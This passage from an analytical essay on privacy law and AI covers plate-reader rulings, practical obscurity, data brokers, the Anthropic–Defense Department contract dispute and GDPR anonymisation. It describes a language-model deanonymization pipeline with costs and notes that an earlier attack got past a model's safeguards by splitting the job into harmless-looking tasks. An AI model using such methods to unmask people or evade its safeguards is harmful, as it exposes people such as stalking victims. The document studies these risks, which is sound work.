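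Other recent rulings also went against drivers. In September, a federal judge in California held that searching Flock's database is not a search in the constitutional sense. A state trial court then dismissed a challenge to San Jose's system of nearly 500 cameras, as the plaintiffs' lawyers report in *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling* (Nishar and Crocker, 2026). The lawyers plan to appeal and argue that the court ignored the Supreme Court's decisions on combining data over time. San Jose has nearly three times as many cameras as Norfolk but is also nearly three times as large, so the two cities have about the same density of cameras.

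In *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, the law professor Tokson (2026) sees recent federal and state cases as a sign that plate readers are unconstitutional. The decisions from Alabama and California make that conclusion look premature. Of these four rulings since *Chatrie*, only Hill's went against the police.

The appeals courts will also have to decide whose cameras to count, which is Kerr's grouping problem again. The Norfolk judge considered the city's 176 cameras, and the police there also have access to 43 privately owned ones. In May 2025, officers in Texas searched 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman who they said had given herself an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared she would bleed to death. A driver who passes two or three cameras a day in one city may pass many more on a trip through several states. Measuring the mosaic one city at a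 time makes little sense if an officer can search all those cameras with one query.

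## Practical obscurity and data for sale

The mosaic theory limits what the government may compile about people. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), the Supreme Court had to decide whether anyone else could see a file that the government had already compiled. A CBS journalist and an association of reporters had asked the FBI for the criminal records of four members of the Medico family. Pennsylvania's crime commission had linked the family's company to organized crime, and the company had allegedly won defense contracts with the help of a corrupt congressman. The FBI released three of the records after the men had died, but withheld the record of Charles Medico, who was still alive.

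The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies, but it exempts law-enforcement records if releasing them could reasonably be expected to invade someone's privacy without good reason. The journalists argued that this exemption could not apply, because the FBI's record (a "rap sheet") listed only arrests, charges and convictions that were already public in some courthouse or police station.

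All nine justices sided with the FBI. Justice Stevens saw a "vast difference" between papers that a diligent person might find by visiting courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerized summary in one place. The difficulty of finding the papers gave people what he called "practical obscurity", and releasing the summary would end it. He judged the value of that obscurity partly by the money the federal government had spent to collect, index and maintain the files. In his view, this spending meant that the information in them was not otherwise freely available.

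The Court weighed Medico's interest against the public's. The Act's purpose is to let citizens see what their government is doing, and a list of Medico's arrests would have revealed nothing directly about the congressman's conduct or the Pentagon's contracts.

### What makes information obscure

Obscurity differs from secrecy and anonymity. A diary in a locked drawer is secret because its owner keeps it from other people. An anonymous review is open to anyone but lacks its author's name. Medico's court papers were obscure because hardly anyone would ever have read them, even though they were open to the public and had his name on them.

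*The Case for Online Obscurity* (Hartzog and Stutzman, 2013) calls online information obscure if it lacks at least one of four things people need to find and understand it. An old court file may lack all four, and an AI agent (a model that can use websites and other software by itself) can often supply what is missing.

| Factor | How a court file can lack it | What an AI agent can do |
|---|---|---|
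| Search visibility | Search engines do not index the court's database | Fill in the database's own search form |
| Unprotected access | The court requires a login, a fee or a visit | Pay the fee, but not read paper that nobody has scanned |
| Identification | The file gives a common name and no birth date | Compare addresses, relatives and ages in other records |
| Clarity | The charges appear as codes and abbreviations | Explain them in plain English |

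Of the four factors, AI changes access least, because a court can keep a barrier in place. The other three mostly depended on how much effort a reader would make.

### What remains when an agent compiles the file

Suppose a landlord wants to know whether an applicant has ever faced charges in the United States, which has about 3,100 counties. A clerk who earned $20 an hour and spent an hour on each county would cost $62,000. If every county had an online index that an AI agent could search for five cents, the search would cost $155. A landlord who knew the applicant's previous addresses could search only those counties for less than a dollar.

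*Reporters Committee* does not prevent this search, because the exemption only lets an agency withhold its own copy. Medico's rap sheet would still be exempt, but the landlord would not need it. The agent's file would be less reliable than the FBI's, which is based on fingerprints. An agent has to match names and other details, so one James Wilson may be refused an apartment because of a burglary committed by another James Wilson. The agent's file would also miss cases that a court has sealed, unless a copy survives elsewhere.

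AI could also weaken the exemption itself. A journalist could use Stevens's reasoning against it, arguing that if an agent can compile the list for a few dollars, the information is freely available, and releasing the FBI's summary would not reduce anyone's privacy. Stevens wrote that the interest in keeping rap sheets obscure "will always be high", but at the time, compiling the same information meant going from one paper archive to another.

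The journalist would probably still lose, because a court must weigh the privacy interest against the public interest in disclosure. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., pointed out in 1989 that even a modest privacy interest prevails when there is no public interest to weigh against it. As long as the list reveals nothing about the government, the FBI can withhold it even if little obscurity remains. Premise 3, that the legal test weakens as more becomes feasible, therefore describes the reasoning in *Reporters Committee* better than the likely outcome of a new case.

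### Booking photos

In another records case, easier searching led a court to expand privacy protection. In 1996, the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, held that people facing federal charges had no privacy interest in their booking photos while their cases were pending, because they had already appeared in open court under their own names. In 2013, the *Detroit Free Press* requested the photos of four Michigan police officers charged with corruption and drug offenses, and the U.S. Marshals Service refused.

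In *Detroit Free Press v. Department of Justice* (2016), the full court overruled its 1996 decision by nine votes to seven. The majority reasoned that the earlier judges could not have known that a booking photo might haunt someone for decades. Back then, the photos appeared in newspapers that readers threw away. By 2016, websites were collecting mug shots, some charged people to remove them, and an employer could find one by searching for a name. The court still allowed disclosure, but required the government to weigh privacy against the public interest in each case. The dissenters thought the public needs to see how the government uses its power to arrest and accuse people.

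Easy searching affects a records request in two ways. It leaves a court with less obscurity to protect when information is already public, and it makes any new release more harmful, because anyone can then find the record for years. In Detroit, only the added harm from release mattered, since the Marshals held photos that nobody had published. Both effects would matter in a case like Medico's, where the same facts were already public in scattered files. So courts are more likely to strengthen protection for information the government has not yet released than for information anyone can already collect. The Detroit ruling covers only photos held by the federal government, and many local police departments publish theirs.

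### A right to obscurity

Freedom-of-information law regulates what agencies release, but private companies compile much of the personal information about people. Data brokers gather it from public records, apps and other companies, and sell it. For *Brokering Safety* (2026), the law professors Sharma, Kadri and Adler interviewed a woman they call Ella, whose former partner had stalked her, at least once while armed. She stopped using the internet, changed her name, moved and found a new career, but he could still find her. Ella could ask brokers to delete her information, but she would have to find and ask each one, and keep checking whether the data had come back. The article proposes a central system in which a victim makes a single request. Brokers would then have to find and remove her information, and keep it from reappearing.

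Hartzog and Selinger support this proposal and argue for a broader right to obscurity. They doubt that a single constitutional right would work and prefer a patchwork of rules. These would include a ban on face recognition, strict limits on keeping and combining identifying data, and public systems like the one for abuse victims.

They also want lawmakers and judges to ask whether visibility foreseeably damages abilities that people need for a dignified life, such as moving around without fear or forming close relationships, instead of whether people expected to be visible. This test would not weaken as people got used to being watched, so it avoids premise 3. But judges would have to decide what a dignified life requires, and Justice Gorsuch objected in *Chatrie* that judges have no authority to enforce their own values.

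In *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law*, another comment on *Brokering Safety*, Cofone (2026) argues that deletion fails because brokers can infer what they have deleted. If every broker erased Ella's new address, someone might still work out roughly where she lives from her mother's address, her past jobs and her phone's location signals. The models that make such inferences learn from patterns in many people's data, so removing one person's records barely affects them. Cofone concludes that a broker's duty should depend on whether its system can still reconstruct the person, not only on whether it still holds her name and address.

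Wrong inferences can help a stalker too. If a broker's system suggests five addresses and one is right, the stalker has only five addresses to check. Other false inferences do harm without making anyone easier to find, as in Cofone's example of a system that wrongly infers that someone has HIV. That person is as obscure as before, in Hartzog and Stutzman's sense, so a right to obscurity might not help.

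Cofone's standard fits the problem better than deletion does, but it would be difficult to enforce. A regulator can easily check whether a record has been deleted, but to check whether a system can still locate Ella, it would have to use the system to try to find her. Even if this year's model failed, a better one might succeed next year. A duty on brokers also wouldn't cover a former partner who gives a general-purpose AI agent the names of her relatives and has it search the open web. The broker rules would still make his search harder, because the agent could no longer buy a finished profile.

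### When the government is the customer

American police and intelligence agencies also buy from data brokers. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* both involved location records that police had demanded from a company, and *Chatrie* left open what happens when police buy such records. Government lawyers have argued that a purchase is not a search, because the seller is free to refuse and anyone else could buy the same data. In 2021, the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for commercial data. It also said that it had allowed searches of this data for Americans' phone locations five times in two and a half years.

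The argument has an obvious weakness, because the privacy interest that *Carpenter* recognized does not depend on how the police get the records. A driver whose phone reveals a visit to a psychiatrist has the same interest in keeping the visit private whether the police bought the records from the company or obtained them with a court order.

Federal statutes leave the same gap. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally stops phone and internet companies from giving customer records to the government without legal process. But it allows them to give many of these records to private parties, and it does not cover most data brokers. A weather app can therefore sell its users' locations to a broker, which can sell them to a government agency.

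The intelligence community's own advisers criticized its rules on such purchases in a report completed in January 2022 and released in June 2023. Agencies had long applied looser rules to publicly available information, which included anything the public could buy. The advisers wrote that this category, which made sense for newspapers and phone books, no longer fits the far more detailed and sensitive data now for sale. They noted that the government could never have forced billions of people to carry tracking devices, yet smartphones had much the same effect. They considered the data valuable for intelligence but warned that officials could misuse it to harm or embarrass people, and they recommended that agencies start by cataloging what they had bought. In 2024, the intelligence agencies adopted a common policy that adds safeguards for sensitive purchases but does not require a warrant.

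The "publicly available" standard is one of the clearest examples of premise 3. It depends on cost because it covers whatever is on the market, and the market has expanded from phone books to phone location data without any change in the definition.

In April 2024, the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 votes to 199. The bill would have stopped government agencies from buying certain records that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The Biden administration opposed it, partly because foreign governments and private companies could still have bought the same data. The Senate never voted on the bill, which lapsed at the end of that Congress. Montana passed its own restrictions in 2025, but they do not bind federal agencies.

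AI makes the gap more important because it lowers the cost of analyzing the data agencies buy. At the prices Staab and colleagues measured for Reddit profiles, inferring eight attributes for each of roughly 260 million American adults would cost about $10 million with GPT-4 and $1.1 billion by hand. Only the GPT-4 cost would be a small item in an intelligence budget. Location records are a different kind of data, so the costs of analyzing them could be quite different.

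### A contract for "all lawful uses"

In 2026, purchased data became part of a public dispute between Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The department's terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but not the two on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

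A term like this takes its limits from statutes and court decisions. If the law never prohibited something because it was impractical, and AI then makes it practical, the contract permits it too, without any change in wording. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, writing that if mass domestic surveillance was currently legal, "this is only because the law has not yet caught up". His example was the government's ability to buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He argued that each record may be harmless but that powerful AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale.

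The department's spokesman said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. He and Amodei may have meant different things by surveillance. The main federal statute on intelligence surveillance chiefly covers the interception of communications, and buying a database of phone locations generally falls outside it. An official could therefore truthfully say that the department conducts no illegal surveillance even if an AI model were searching purchased location records for everyone in Ohio.

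The Defense Department's main objection was that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over the military's operational decisions. In an internal memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael complained of terms that would constrain the department "beyond what is in the law". Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested at a December 2025 meeting that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the department on similar grounds, arguing that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical technology.

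The department has a point about accountability, since voters can replace a president or a member of Congress but not the head of an AI company. A supplier's restriction also lasts only until the customer finds another supplier. But the department treats everything lawful as approved by elected officials. That may be wrong because, on Surden's account of cost, legislators have little reason to forbid conduct that is already too expensive to be common. The House had even voted to restrict one of the practices in question.

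The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's restriction was purely contractual. The company could not see the department's prompts or shut down a model after delivery, so the protection it offered depended on officials honoring the contract.

On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, he said, the department would label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

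### OpenAI's terms

Within hours, OpenAI reached an agreement in principle to supply models in Anthropic's place. *All Lawful Use*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts that observers doubted the agreement's safeguards because Hegseth had just refused similar ones from Anthropic. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the original contract protected only "private information", which did not rule out data bought from brokers.

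On March 2, the two sides added language saying that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, consistent with applicable laws. The language, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) published, also says that the department understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including through "commercially acquired" personal information. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the services without a new agreement.

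The sentence on commercial data goes further than the law, since it restricts purchases that Congress has left legal. The department accepted this limit on lawful surveillance from OpenAI within days of punishing Anthropic for insisting on one. The two companies' clauses may differ in strength, however. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal with the Department of Defense* argues that the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could remove much of the protection. For example, if an analyst asked the model to look for foreign agents in purchased location data from ten million phones, most of them belonging to Americans, the model would have to examine everyone's movements. The analyst could still say that only foreigners were under deliberate surveillance.

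OpenAI also tried to protect the contract from changes in the law. *Perfectly Transparent*, by the blogger drew337494, quotes an answer in which the company explains that the contract refers to surveillance laws and policies "as they exist today", so the department must follow them even if the government later relaxes them. This would help if Congress repealed a privacy statute, but not if the law stayed the same and AI could do more within it, which is the change that worried Amodei. The contract preserves the gaps in the law of 2026, and a better model could be used to exploit them more fully. Only the sentence about commercial data directly addresses one of those gaps.

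### Two courts, two answers

The department labeled Anthropic a risk under two statutes, so the company sued in two courts. Both cases were about whether the department could punish a supplier that refused its terms, not whether the government may buy Americans' data.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. One of the statutes addresses the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military system, and she found no basis for thinking that Anthropic would do so. The day after the department formally applied the label, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on contract terms. Lin also noted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

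On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled the opposite way under the other statute, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that treating Anthropic as a risk was reasonable after it had refused to allow the two uses, and he rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority worried that an "overly constrained" model might shut down unexpectedly during an operation. Lin had found that Anthropic could not shut down a model it had delivered, though a model could still refuse a task because of its training.

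At the hearing in May, the judges in the majority had also stressed how unpredictable AI is. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That concern applies to Anthropic's competitors too, and in the California case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model.

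Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes. Lin's blocks the government-wide ban and the order to military contractors, while the Washington ruling keeps Anthropic out of military contracts. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's words describe different threats. The full court had not announced a decision by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018.

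## Anonymity defined by the effort needed to identify someone

Companies often remove names from data before they sell or share it. Their purpose is more legal than technical, as Rijo notes in *Explaining de-identification* (2026), because privacy laws mostly regulate data about identifiable people. Under the GDPR, a company that holds personal data needs a legal basis for using it, must tell people how it uses their data, and must often let them see the data or have it deleted. These duties don't apply to anonymous data.

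Recital 26 of the GDPR, part of the explanatory text that courts use to interpret the law, treats data as personal if the holder or another person could identify someone in it by means "reasonably likely to be used". To decide which means qualify, a court considers objective factors such as the cost and time needed to identify someone, given the available technology and how it is developing.

This standard therefore depends on how much effort identification takes. As written, it grows stronger as technology improves, unlike *Kyllo* or the American rules on "publicly available" data. When identifying people becomes easier, more data counts as personal and more duties apply, without any change in the law. As with the inference test for mosaics, premise 3 is only half right, because the standard changes with the technology but does not weaken.

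### Who must be able to identify the person

Patrick Breyer, a German politician, sued the German government because its websites stored visitors' IP addresses, the numbers that mark internet connections. The government could not identify a visitor from the address alone, but the visitor's internet provider could. In *Breyer* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that the addresses were personal data in the government's hands if it had a legal way to identify visitors with the provider's help. German law generally did not let a provider give the government a customer's name directly, but after a cyberattack the government could get it through the authorities.

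The Court added that a means of identifying someone is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it, or if it takes so much time, money and labor that the risk of identification is insignificant in practice. The Court was applying a 1995 directive with a recital similar to the GDPR's, because the GDPR took effect only in 2018. After *Breyer*, firms had to treat large quantities of information as personal data, according to White & Case's *EU Digital Omnibus package* (2026).

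The dispute in *EDPS v SRB* (2025) began after the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in June 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on a preliminary decision about compensation. It sent some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte, with codes in place of names. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how EU institutions handle data, that the SRB had not told them it would share data with Deloitte.

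The press release Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) gives three holdings:

- A personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expressed it.
- Coded data is not personal data for everyone in every case. If the coding really prevents a recipient from identifying people, the data may be anonymous for that recipient.
- The SRB's duty to inform people depended on whether the SRB could identify them when it collected the comments. What Deloitte could do made no difference to that duty.

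The same file can thus be personal data for one company and anonymous for another, as Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains. Its status depends on whether each holder can realistically identify the people in it, and AI is making holders' abilities more alike. Deloitte could not turn a code back into a name while only the SRB held the key, but the codes did not hide what shareholders wrote. If a shareholder had mentioned a former employer, a home town and the year she retired, a language model with web access might now identify her from the comment alone.

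### The proposal to change the definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Information would not be personal data for an organization that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if someone else could. For example, if a hospital sent coded brain scans to a start-up and kept the list of names, the scans would fall outside the GDPR for the start-up. They would not become personal data for the start-up merely because a later recipient might be able to identify the patients.

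The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, objected jointly with the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The Council, which represents the member states, had dropped the new definition from its draft by February 2026, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. The Council's negotiating position, announced on October 21 in its *Digital rulebook* (2026), keeps the existing definition and adds standards for coded data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament still had to settle its position before the final negotiations could begin, so the definition remains unchanged for now.

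The proposal would stop courts from counting a key or database that only somebody else has. This would make a large difference for the brain scans but less for free text, because the start-up can buy the same AI agent as everybody else. Even under the narrower definition, free text would keep becoming personal data because identifying people from it is cheap.

Regulators expect the anonymous status of data to change. Under the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which were open for comment until October 30, data can be anonymous for one holder but not for another. According to Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Draft Guidelines* (2026), companies should reassess anonymized datasets periodically because AI may raise the risk of identification over time.

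But a contract may keep data legally anonymous after the technical obstacles to identifying people have gone. Another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, requires Google's parent company to anonymize search data and share it with rival search engines. The EDPB accepted safeguards that rest partly on contracts, although it called the records of users' clicks highly unique, according to Rijo (2026), in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*. The board's chair, Talus (2026), warned the Commission that the measures might not be sufficient in other cases. If a promise not to identify anyone is enough, better AI does not change the data's status for a rival that signed the promise, even though it makes it easier for a thief to identify people from a stolen copy.

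### The American health-privacy rule

In 1997, graduate student Latanya Sweeney matched public voter rolls with hospital records without names and found the medical history of the governor of Massachusetts. She later calculated that ZIP code, birth date and gender could single out 87% of Americans. Geist recounts in *Is Data De-Identification Dead?* that privacy rules around the world came to include standards for de-identification in response.

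In the United States, the rules under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, give a hospital two ways to de-identify patient records. An expert can determine that there is a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the records, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. Or the hospital can remove 18 listed kinds of identifier, including names, full birth dates and, in most areas, the last two digits of the ZIP code, provided it does not actually know that the remaining information could identify someone.

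The expert's test works like Recital 26, since an honest expert will approve fewer releases as identification gets easier. It is narrower in one respect, because it considers the anticipated recipient, while Recital 26 also counts means that other people might use. The list stays the same however easy identification becomes, so a hospital that follows it can still release a note about a violinist in her forties who broke her wrist falling off a stage in Ohio in 2024. In 2003, somebody would have had to search the state's local newspapers to identify the patient in a similar note, but an AI agent can now do that search.

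The federal health department's 2012 guidance acknowledges that technology changes, and describes experts who certify data as de-identified only for a limited time. But under the guidance, data already released does not lose that status just because the certificate expires. Only future releases need a new expert review.

### Experiments on identifying people

Early experiments mostly used structured data. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye and colleagues studied fifteen months of phone records from 1.5 million people, which gave locations by the hour and to the nearest antenna. Four of these points were enough to single out 95% of the people. Making the data coarser did not help much, because the share of unique records fell roughly with the tenth root of the resolution. Data ten times as coarse would still leave about 79% as many people unique. To put a name to a unique record,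 however, an attacker would have to know from another source that a particular person had been at those four places.

Online posts were harder to match because they are not organized in columns like a database. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could identify the people who wrote them. The study used 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarized each user's posts, removed names, links and usernames, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 people (67%), named the wrong person 25 times, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so each correct identification cost roughly $1.50 to $6.

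To test larger groups, they built a system that works in four steps.

1. A model extracts personal details from each user's posts.
2. The system converts the details into a list of numbers and finds the candidates whose lists are most similar.
3. A stronger model reads the closest candidates and picks one or none.
4. The system scores its confidence in each match, so that an attacker can discard doubtful ones.

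They compared this with a method adapted from a well-known attack on Netflix data, which had matched anonymous film ratings to public profiles. In the table, recall is the share of people a method correctly matches when its confidence threshold is set so that 99% of its answers are right.

| Task | People to match | Candidates | Recall, older method | Recall, language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
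| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | 987 | about 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| Same Reddit user in different film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |
| Same Reddit user, posts at least a year apart | 5,000 | 10,000 | near 0% | about 33% |

Most of the improvement in the LinkedIn test came from the third step, without which recall was 4.4%. The figure for film fans was low because about half of them had mentioned only one film in both places. At 90% precision (the share of answers that are right), the system matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

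These figures probably overstate the danger to careful people. Someone who links a Hacker News account to LinkedIn was not trying to hide, and two halves of one Reddit account resemble each other more than two separate accounts would. The agent did less well on real interview transcripts that Anthropic had published with some identifying details removed. Of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, it apparently identified nine and got two wrong, though the researchers had to judge the matches themselves. They also cite work by Nyffenegger and colleagues in which even the best language models struggled to identify people in anonymized court decisions.

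One of the more alarming claims in Lermen and colleagues' paper goes beyond its evidence. They estimate that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, their system could find at least 9% of those who did, at 90% precision. That would require no more than about one false match per million people without a match. The researchers tested 5,000 such people. Even if the system made no mistakes on them, its true error rate could be as high as 6 in 10,000, in which case fewer than 2% of its matches would be right. The estimate matters much less for a stalker who already knows that the victim posts on a site than for someone who searches the whole site for names.

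Newer models can identify some writers without searching the web at all, as Desai and colleagues found with anonymous reviews.

Websites can make such attacks harder by limiting how fast anyone can download posts, detecting automated collection and refusing bulk exports. AI companies can train models to refuse such requests, or watch for users who try to unmask people. Lermen and colleagues doubt that these safeguards will stop the attacks, because each step looks like ordinary summarizing, searching or ranking. An earlier attack on the interviews got around a model's safeguards by splitting the job into harmless-looking tasks. A publisher could also have a language model reword the text before release, but what the text says tends to still contain identifying clues.

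### One dataset in 2016 and 2026

Suppose that in 2016 a members-only forum for software engineers published the posts of 1,000 members for research. It replaced usernames with random numbers, kept the key matching the two, and deleted names and links. Because the original posts were never public, nobody could find an author by pasting a sentence into a search engine.

Assume a skilled investigator would have needed three hours to identify each member, at $50 an hour. The other figures below come from the Hacker News experiments and are applied as if the forum's members were equally easy to identify.

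| Factor in Recital 26 | 2016 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of trying to identify all members | $150,000 | $1,000 to $4,000 |
| Time per member | 3 hours of skilled work | minutes of computing |
| Result with automated technology | about 1 correct match | about 670 correct names and 74 wrong ones |

The posts were personal data for the forum in both years because it has the key. They were arguably anonymous for a stranger who downloaded the file in 2016. A court could have found that hardly anyone would spend $150,000 to identify a thousand engineers, although an employer looking for one critic might have spent $150. In 2026, the stranger would struggle to argue that the posts were anonymous. Even if the agent could identify only one member in ten, each correct name would cost $10 to $40.

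It is harder to say whether the file is anonymous for a university that received it under a contract forbidding identification. The contract might keep it anonymous under the approach the EDPB took to Google's data, but the file would not be anonymous if judged on the experiments alone.

### Why protection can fall while the law expands

The engineers now have more rights on paper than in 2016, but they are easier to identify. If 400 people downloaded the file, 400 copies will remain after the forum deletes its own. A former student may have one on an old laptop and no reason to think about it. Nobody notifies the people holding these copies when an AI company releases a model that can identify the people in old files. Periodic reassessment helps only if the holder remembers the data and knows about the guidance.

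Even a conscientious holder can have trouble carrying out the new duties. To tell the engineers about the file, the student would first have to identify them, which is the harm the law is meant to prevent. Article 11 of the GDPR does not require a holder to identify people solely to comply with the law, but then the engineers may never learn that the student has their posts. An IAPP opinion piece makes a similar point about AI inferences, noting that people can use rights of access or objection only once a company recognizes whose data it has.

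In Surden's model, the cost C of identifying an engineer has fallen from $150 to a few dollars. The new duties mostly restrain companies that regulators can see, which were the least likely to unmask anyone. The legal penalty L has risen for these companies, and some will take old files offline or stop publishing new ones. L has hardly risen for someone who runs an agent at home, because nobody is likely to notice.

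Banning re-identification would not fully close this gap. Geist points out that earlier Canadian proposals targeted deliberate re-identification, whereas an AI system may piece together an identity from scattered public information while answering a routine question. He proposes auditing what AI systems infer and restricting how they combine and disclose personal profiles.

### The "law of everything" objection

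If the definition of personal data keeps expanding with technology, it could cover nearly every record of human activity. A café with a box of unsigned comment cards might need a legal basis for keeping them. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complains that regulators' interpretations have already turned the GDPR into a "law of everything". A broad definition could also discourage anonymization, since a company that gets no legal benefit from removing names may leave them in. digidata's *Context Is Not a Loophole* argues that if lawful anonymization becomes too unattractive, companies will keep using personal data under heavier and more opaque compliance arrangements.

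The test does have limits. A thermometer reading from an empty field identifies nobody, however good the model, and *Breyer* excludes means that are illegal or take disproportionate effort. The GDPR also gives companies reasons to replace names with codes even when the data remains personal, since it treats this as a security measure and considers it when judging whether a use is lawful. A narrower definition of personal data would not make anyone harder to identify, and it would leave the engineers without a claim against a company that carelessly leaked their posts, just when such a leak had become more dangerous.

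The objection is stronger against the duties than against the definition. Keeping the forum's file on an encrypted drive takes the student almost no effort and protects all 1,000 engineers. Writing to each of them would take much more work and require their names. Legislators could keep the broad definition but require only encrypted storage from people who hold old data and don't want to identify anyone.

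## How courts and legislatures restore lost protection

The European definition of personal data expands automatically as identification gets easier, but most of the American rules don't, so courts or legislatures have to change them. According to premise 4, neither does so in time. The law of police searches is a good test of that claim because American judges have been adapting it to new technology for about a century.

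### Tightening and loosening the rules

In *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2011), Kerr imagines a "Year Zero" in which nobody has any tools. Criminals have no cars or telephones, and police have no cameras. Police may watch people in public and question witnesses, but they need probable cause to arrest someone and usually a warrant to search a home. These rules give police a certain amount of power, and each new tool changes that amount even if the rules stay the same. Kerr argues that judges then adjust the rules to bring police power back to roughly its earlier level.

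When a tool helps the police, judges tighten the rules. In *Knotts*, the Supreme Court let officers follow a beeper along public roads, where they could have followed the car by eye. The next year, in *United States v. Karo* (1984), it held that officers need a warrant to monitor a beeper inside a home, because without the beeper they would have had to go in. Kerr concludes that the two decisions gave police with beepers the same basic powers as police without them. That holds for what officers may find out, but beepers also made pursuit about 2.6 times cheaper, so police could afford to use these powers more often.

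When a tool helps criminals, judges loosen the rules for police. Before cars, a smuggler had to carry contraband in a sack or a wagon, slowly and more or less in the open. By the end of the 1920s, around 80% of American families owned a car, which could carry hidden liquor for hours at the speed of a locomotive. The Supreme Court allowed police to search a car without a warrant, and even rip open the upholstery, if they had probable cause to think it contained contraband. Kerr finds the Court's official reasons weak. One is that drivers expect little privacy because police often search cars, which is circular. The other is that a car may leave before officers can get a warrant, but a separate exception already covers emergencies. Kerr thinks the need to restore lost police power explains the rule better. By the same reasoning, if suspects used AI to hide evidence, judges might give police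 more freedom.

Slobogin (2011) objects that Kerr's theory is essentially originalism, the view that the Constitution keeps the meaning it had when it was adopted, with the same problems. Slobogin also thinks most of Kerr's examples support the theory poorly. *Kyllo*, which Kerr calls an easy case, does restore privacy, but it guarantees that protection only where the technology is not in general public use. By 2011, as Kerr acknowledges, the public routinely used infrared thermometers that cost about $50, and it was no longer clear that police needed a warrant to point one at a house.

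*Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a review of Kerr's 2025 book, calls his theory "virtually unfalsifiable" because a court can be said to follow it whether it keeps the old rule or changes it. For example, Kerr accepts that phone tracking greatly expands police power, but thinks the Court in *Carpenter* should have kept the old rule because cell-tower records were too imprecise to justify a new one. If Kerr and the Court can disagree about phone tracking, the theory is unlikely to predict whether judges will adjust the rules for cheap inference. Kerr claims only that judges try to restore the balance, not that they succeed, so the theory is compatible with premise 4.

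### Translating a protection

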